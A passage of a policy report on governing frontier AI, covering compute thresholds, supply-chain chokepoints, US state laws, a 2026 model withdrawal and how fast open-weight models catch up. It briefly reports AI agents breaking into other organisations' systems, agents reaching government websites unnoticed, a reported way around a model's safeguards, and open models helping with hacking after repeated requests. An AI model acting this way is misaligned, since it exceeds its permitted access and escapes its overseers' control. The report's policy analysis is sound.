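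The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. "Governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also scored 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Firms that supply computing power and data also scored fairly low. The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible, a category that could easily include robot integrators.

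These results give some support to horizontal rules for models. Saeri and colleagues reason that a safeguard in a model can reduce several risks at once, because one model can contribute to many harms. But the experts were considering AI risks across society, and they rated manufacturing as one of the less vulnerable sectors. Their scores are weak evidence about who should prevent a robot arm from hitting a worker, since a fence may help more than any change to the model.

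The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths. The experts were specialists in the risks they rated, and some had put themselves forward, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. About four-fifths came from Europe or North America.

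Saeri and colleagues see both a benefit and a danger in spreading responsibility widely. If developers, deployers and users all take precautions, one may catch what another misses. But they warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share responsibility that no one ends up holding it. They also worry that the two highest-scoring groups, developers and governments, could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, and that everyone else's precautions should add to theirs.

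The study cannot show how to write this into law, because it asked for a single score instead of asking separately who could act, who should act, and which measures would work. Those questions have different answers for the robot in the car plant, where Google can change the model, the integrator can add a fence, and the factory owner can stop the line. EU law already makes the integrator responsible for the fence and the owner responsible for daily operation. It is much less clear who must ensure that a change to the model is safe for the robots that use it.

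## Which parts of AI development are concentrated enough to regulate?

To enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, regulators must be able to find the companies that train them. Frontier developers, the few organisations that train the most capable models, are fairly easy to find. Most of them buy chips from one designer, which depends on one manufacturer. A government may therefore need to reach only the few companies that train these models or supply the chips, rather than everyone who works on AI.

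### The supply chain

AI development has several chokepoints, a term policy researchers use for stages with so few suppliers that rules applied there affect most of what follows.

| Stage | Main companies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost every leading chip |
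| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three leading makers |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | About three-fifths of the world market |
| Paid access to models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (United States) | About 88% of use by large US businesses |

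The first two stages are the most concentrated. ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China. Stanford HAI describes TSMC as a single point of dependency because it makes the chips for both Nvidia and its rival AMD. Some production has moved to the United States since 2025, however. Huawei, which designs its own chips in China, has a small but growing share of world capacity.

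The world's AI computing capacity came to about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Stanford HAI estimated these figures from company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million in May 2026, with frontier developers using less than half of it. A rule that applied only to those developers would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips uncovered.

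The chips sit in data centres. The United States has 5,427 of these, more than ten times as many as Germany, Britain or China. The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power because a small server hall counts the same as a campus with 100,000 chips. Electricity capacity is more informative. AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the state of New York uses at its peak. Companies cannot easily hide these buildings because they need so much electricity.

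At the end of the chain, most businesses reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) warns about dependence, citing an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that puts three suppliers' combined share at 88%. Both sources have an interest in the subject, since the article's author works for Reflection, a company that backs open-weight models, and Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). An earlier Menlo survey, of 150 technical decision-makers in summer 2025, put the same three suppliers' share at 77%. Businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers do not need a supplier's API, so the 88% probably overstates how much businesses depend on the three. Even so, the estimate suggests that most large American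 businesses get their AI from the same few suppliers, which the adoption surveys left open.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Officials can count a company's chips, and if they also know how fast the chips are and how long they ran, they can calculate the most compute the company could have used. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, and the buyer cannot copy one, whereas anyone with a file of model weights can copy it in minutes. Few companies make the chips, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

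These properties make control possible, but governments still have to enforce it. No government has a complete register of who owns the world's AI chips, and smugglers have got restricted chips past American export controls. The chokepoints are also in different countries. The United States can put pressure on the Netherlands and Taiwan, but most governments have no such influence over any stage of the supply chain.

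Rules for new chips would take effect quickly. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips sold over the next twelve months will make up about 70% of the total by the end of that period (1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.70). A government that started tracking sales today could therefore know about most of the world's capacity within a year, even without tracking older chips.

### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

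For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

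Two models that publish both numbers fall on either side of the EU's line.

| | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 18 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| 6ND | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Compared with 10²⁵ | 22% below | Nearly four times as much |

Alibaba's model would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 23 trillion tokens. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop training a little early, but its model would be slightly weaker.

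The calculation is much less certain when a developer keeps N and D secret, as many now do. For such models, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, although the true figure is below it. Regulators can demand the real numbers, but researchers and competitors cannot, so they may be unable to tell whether a company has broken the rules.

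Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the developer of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. By Cursor's own figures, its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as training the base model did, so Cursor would be responsible for Composer 2 if it counts as a general-purpose model.

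### How many models and companies are over the line?

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. The 33 came from twelve developers: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American state laws, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

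The number of models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the middle projection is right, the American threshold will soon cover about as many models as the European one did in mid-2025. The number of companies above the American threshold today is harder to establish because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose so little about training. It is probably between two, the number in mid-2025, and twelve, the number that had crossed the lower European threshold by then.

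Crossing the EU's line also takes relatively little hardware. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 of them running for 90 days. That is 0.02% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and at $2 per chip per hour the run would cost about $14 million. Crossing the 10²⁶ line would take ten times as much. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Still, many companies far from the frontier could afford to cross the EU's line, and it will cover more and more of them unless the Commission raises it.

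### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois define "large frontier developers" similarly. Under California's law, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
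|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, register with the state, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The revenue test protects universities and small companies from the heaviest duties. It would also exempt a laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a very powerful model before selling anything. California partly closes this gap by requiring smaller frontier developers to publish some information about each new model and report serious incidents.

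The Illinois audit is the strongest check, since California and New York depend largely on what companies report about themselves. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Neither California nor New York gives officials a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market within hours. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has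 taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models.

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to AP. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

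The government also influenced OpenAI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

The legal basis for all this is weak. An executive order from earlier in June set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models before release. Just Security argues that the president could not have made such reviews compulsory without a law authorising them. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

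Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June order followed no formal test or agreed threshold, used export law for something it was not designed to do, and came only after customers had started to rely on the models. It was also hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

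The episode is strong evidence that a government has power over a frontier developer in its own country, but much weaker evidence that it will use that power well. The episode also depended on Anthropic controlling the computers that ran the models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies.

### The White House commitments of September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Each is also meant to have a team that prevents unintended intrusions, after several cases in which AI agents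 broke into other organisations' systems (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*).

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitments.

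The agreement therefore shows how few people a government has to bring together, but not that it can make them do anything burdensome. Nvidia, which also signed, trains some large models but matters mainly as a supplier to nearly everyone else, and the commitments place no obligations on it as a supplier.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more orderly way to do what the Commerce Department did in June. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and tell the government in confidence about the compute, data, safety tests and any known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

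Because the duty falls on buyers too, it would also affect foreign developers that want American customers. Hadfield leaves some practical questions open, including how software would check a registration each time it calls a model, and whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should also have to check.

### Can capable AI slip under the thresholds?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what AI can do, partly because developers keep learning to train good models with less compute. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and, according to Stanford HAI, comparable results on several benchmarks. However, Stanford HAI's chart shows a sizable gap on at least one test, a 2025 mathematics competition for high-school students, where Olmo 3 scored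 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%.

Frontier developers benefit from the same discoveries as everyone else, so whoever uses the most compute should stay ahead. This common argument is a good reason to use compute thresholds to find the leading companies, but a weak reason to rely on them to prevent a particular danger. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today to give real help with a biological weapon. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model just below the EU's threshold could give the same help in a little over two years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Hadfield avoids part of the problem by treating the threshold as the point where governments stop understanding the technology, rather than the point where it becomes dangerous.

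A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses after training, which also affects how well it performs. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can improve its answers by working for longer or by combining several attempts. With one such technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on some benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

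Extra work still needs chips, though, and many users rent them from cloud companies. Goemans and colleagues consider three ways these companies could watch for misuse: checking customers' identities, scanning a small part of their activity for signs of danger, and looking for unusual surges in computing. Identity checks and scanning may conflict with privacy law, and a customer searching for software flaws to exploit may not use enough compute to stand out. The methods look more promising together, since a surge combined with a warning from a scanner could justify a closer look, but nobody has yet studied in depth whether this would be legal or affordable.

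People can also make a system more capable without changing the model, by connecting it to tools, giving it better instructions or having several copies work together. Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw in 2024. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out cyber-espionage. Such additions cost little compared with training, and once people know how to build one, the method spreads freely. A developer that tests its model before release cannot predict everything others will build with it.

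Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the impressive examples used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model is still the best place to intervene. But they argue that, as ordinary models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things with them even if control of the most powerful systems stays concentrated. They want to keep rules for models and add others. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose models the thresholds cover, so the company has an interest in sharing responsibility. The argument is still convincing, and some of the additional rules they discuss would apply to Google DeepMind itself.

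A developer can spread one training run over several data centres, so a rule that applies only to very large individual sites might not cover it. The run still takes the same number of operations, and someone has to buy or rent the chips, so regulators can add up compute by company instead of by building. This becomes harder if the sites are in different countries or belong to different cloud companies, because no single supplier or government then knows the total.

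### Regulating companies instead of models

Because of these problems, some researchers propose applying rules to the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would cover a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research, and the company's duties would apply to everything it does with AI. Regulators would look at how it makes decisions, who can delay a release, how well it protects its model weights and whether employees can report problems safely. Stricter versions would require companies to hold a licence.

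The main advantage of a company-wide rule is that it covers more. A model-by-model rule may not apply until a company releases a model, but a powerful model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. A company-wide rule can also require a new review when the developer gives an old model better tools or more computing time to answer, even though training compute has not changed. And regulators would not have to decide whether each update to a model counts as a new model.

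The state laws already partly regulate companies rather than individual models. They identify a company by the compute used for one of its models, then set the weight of its duties by its revenue, and the safety framework applies to the company. The September commitments go further because they include audits and board committees, which concern only how a company is run.

Goemans and colleagues see three weaknesses. Company rules do little about open-weight models or scattered groups of developers. Licences may protect established companies from new competitors. And a company may treat the rules as paperwork, with a committee that meets and signs forms but never delays a product. The last problem seems the most serious for the September commitments, because the auditors' reports will go to members of the company's own board. An outside regulator with a right to see the reports would make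 empty compliance much riskier.

### Scherer's prediction after ten years

Scherer was right that large companies might come to dominate the most advanced AI, and that computing power might be the reason. His worry that companies would escape strict rules by moving abroad now looks weaker, because AI work no longer has a small physical footprint. A company that wanted to move its data centres overseas would need a new site, a large supply of electricity and, in many countries, American permission to import the chips, though Trump suggested in September that local opposition could force such moves. It could more easily move its legal headquarters, but a state where it still sells its models could still regulate it.

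Such companies are as easy to identify as Scherer expected, but a regulator that knows who built a system may not know what it does. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the activity. OpenAI was one of the most closely watched companies in the world, yet it could not have told a regulator about the problem in time.

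Regulating frontier models also leaves out many risks. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 and found none, so the biological design tools that worry some researchers fall below every current compute threshold. Open-weight models from abroad are another gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework excludes open models and relies on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to offer.

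Concentration creates a danger of shared faults, and it also lets one government's order affect customers everywhere. Anthropic's customers around the world lost two models in one evening because of a decision in Washington that their own governments had no part in.

Much of the everyday harm from AI comes from models well below the frontier. A vision model that finds metal brackets for a robot arm may take less than a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold to train, so its mistakes are a matter for factory safety rules.

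## How fast do advanced capabilities spread?

Even if a government knows who the frontier developers are, it may have little time before others can match their models. By most recent estimates, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. This delay is much shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest.

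### How a capability leaves its first developer

Published research is the oldest way that capabilities spread. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Companies now publish less, but competitors still gain something useful just from learning that a method works.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. Someone who has worked on a large training run knows which experiments failed, which papers rarely report.

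An open-weight release spreads much more at once, because anyone who downloads the model gets the result of the training without repeating it.

A company can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers, a method called distillation. The company never sees the original weights, but it avoids much of the work of finding good training examples. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) lists distillation of American models among the methods Chinese developers use, along with smuggled chips and data centres abroad. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. Developers can close such accounts, but the questions may look much like those of ordinary customers.

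### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even without copying, followers benefit as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, the amount needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute the first developer needed, and h is the halving time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated h in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They found that h was about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

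Suppose a capability first takes 10²⁶ operations, or about $140 million in rented chips, and the number of operations required halves every h months. If h is eight, the number halves three times in two years, so the same capability then takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and costs about $18 million. If h is five, it takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and if h is fourteen, it takes 3.0 × 10²⁵. The uncertainty about h makes an eightfold difference in the operations required after two years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

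More efficient training also helps the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, which lets more organisations afford a given capability, and a performance effect, which gives every organisation, including the richest, a better model for the same money. A company that still spends $140 million after two years gets what would have cost $1.1 billion at the start, so it can stay ahead while the old capability spreads.

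Which effect matters more depends on the danger. Help with making a dangerous virus remains harmful even if someone else has a better model, so the access effect is the main worry. In cybersecurity, defenders with the newest model may find and fix flaws before attackers with an older one can exploit them.

The formula alone predicts a much longer delay than researchers observe. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about eleven times as high. With h at eight months, an elevenfold saving should take 28 months. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

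Distillation and published research probably explain part of the difference. The estimate for GPT-5 may also be too high, and Kimi's score may overstate its ability if its developer trained it for well-known tests. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders describe a lag of about two years behind the United States, caused by a shortage of compute. That lag is close to what the formula predicts.

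### Estimates of the lag

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that was as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), defines the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5.

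Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have made similar comparisons. AISI published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A post on the web forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, combines 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own measurements.

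| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
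| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

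AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and a model that stalls may lack the ability to plan that far ahead rather than hacking skills. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's figures point slightly the other way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability widened a little after October 2025, when it was about three months. However, Epoch AI's four-month average gap in general ability covers January to May 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, and its cybersecurity figure dates from October. It is therefore hard to say whether hacking skills spread faster or slower than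 other skills.

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. Anyone can study a public benchmark, and its questions may end up in a model's training data. Open models appear about four months further behind when the questions are private, which suggests that public scores overstate their abilities.

The lag also depends on when someone measures it. It grows by a month every month until the next good open model arrives, then drops suddenly. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, smooths this out, but a comparison based on one new model does not.

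All these figures describe past releases, and this is their most important limitation for policy. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match these gains. The figures also count from a model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then.

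Stanford HAI's AI Index compares countries instead. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The leaders score around 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. People asking ordinary questions may not notice a difference that would matter in a 20-hour cyberattack, so this small gap could still be consistent with a lag of several months. The comparison also includes closed Chinese models, so it doesn't measure how fast open ones catch up.

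### Who uses open-weight models?

Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones, and a business can run them without sending its data to the developer. The developer also cannot change or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads indicate use only roughly, since one copy can serve thousands of people or nobody. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) also describes Chinese models as widely adopted, but urges governments to find out how people use them before making policy.

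Some users want independence from the United States. In June 2026, an order made Anthropic switch off two models. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The article calls these announcements responses to American policy. Their timing and advertising may have been, but both projects must have started before the order because nobody builds such a model in a day.

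Chinese models have been especially successful in Africa. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Some of them probably use the company's free chatbot, so they depend on DeepSeek's servers just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI's.

Lawfare has also compared China's open models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. A country that downloads a model has more freedom, because it can keep the model or replace it with another. The comparison fits better with the data centres and cloud services that a country may buy to run the model.

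### Evidence of misuse

Low prices help attackers as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased sharply since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency had seen quicker, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new kinds, and it thought ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence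 that restricting those models would stop them, since some attackers used resold access instead.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows that attackers could use AI to exploit browser flaws before users receive the fix. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix, anyone can read the changed code and see where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim and worked on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

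Defenders use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods within a week as criminal groups can.

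### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restrictions is that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. If criminals misuse a closed model, its developer can ban them, add filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once other people have copies. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests, so AISI did not need to undo its training.

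Some open models are released with weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. According to Just Security, in CAISI's tests one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

Opponents of restrictions emphasise research and competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open models with open-source software, which runs most of the internet and is used by the US military. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, also need open weights because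 some experiments require access to a model's internal workings.

These companies have money at stake. Microsoft rents out the computers on which many people run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Anthropic also argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. A ban on open weights would not prevent this.

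R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can easily get it. This is a sensible question to ask about each release. Banning one more model achieves little if several public models can already do the same dangerous thing, but even a six-month delay may be worthwhile if no open model can do it yet.

A government can allow some releases and restrict others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release between fully open and fully closed. Cheung and Wang think China is moving in this direction, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to security reviews, and the most sensitive models limited to domestic use. However, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that there is no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities, so officials will sometimes put a model in the wrong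 tier. If they wrongly allow an open release, they cannot reverse it later.

China's policy on open-weight models matters more than most countries' because its companies make the leading ones. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but he also asked for security and control in the same speech (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

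The draft is milder than that title suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. But the licence requirement would let officials stop a company from publishing its weights, so they could restrict open releases later without another change in the law.

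### What can export controls still reach?

Export controls can do very little about weights that are already public, and governments have mostly stopped trying. As *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, a January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights exempted all published weights because officials had decided that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later. China's October draft also exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

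Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if a government restricts a model before its release, as China proposes, or restricts the chips needed to train the next one.

The newest American rule, from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have required a licence since 19 November if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence for such chips, because American officials fear that some of them would end up in China.

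Running a published model also takes chips, though far fewer than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of at least 18 H100 chips. That is too much for a laptop, but it is a small amount of computing power, and a criminal group could rent 18 chips for $36 an hour at $2 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Chip controls can therefore slow down companies building new open models, but they will rarely prevent the misuse of models already published.

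### What can people do in a few months?

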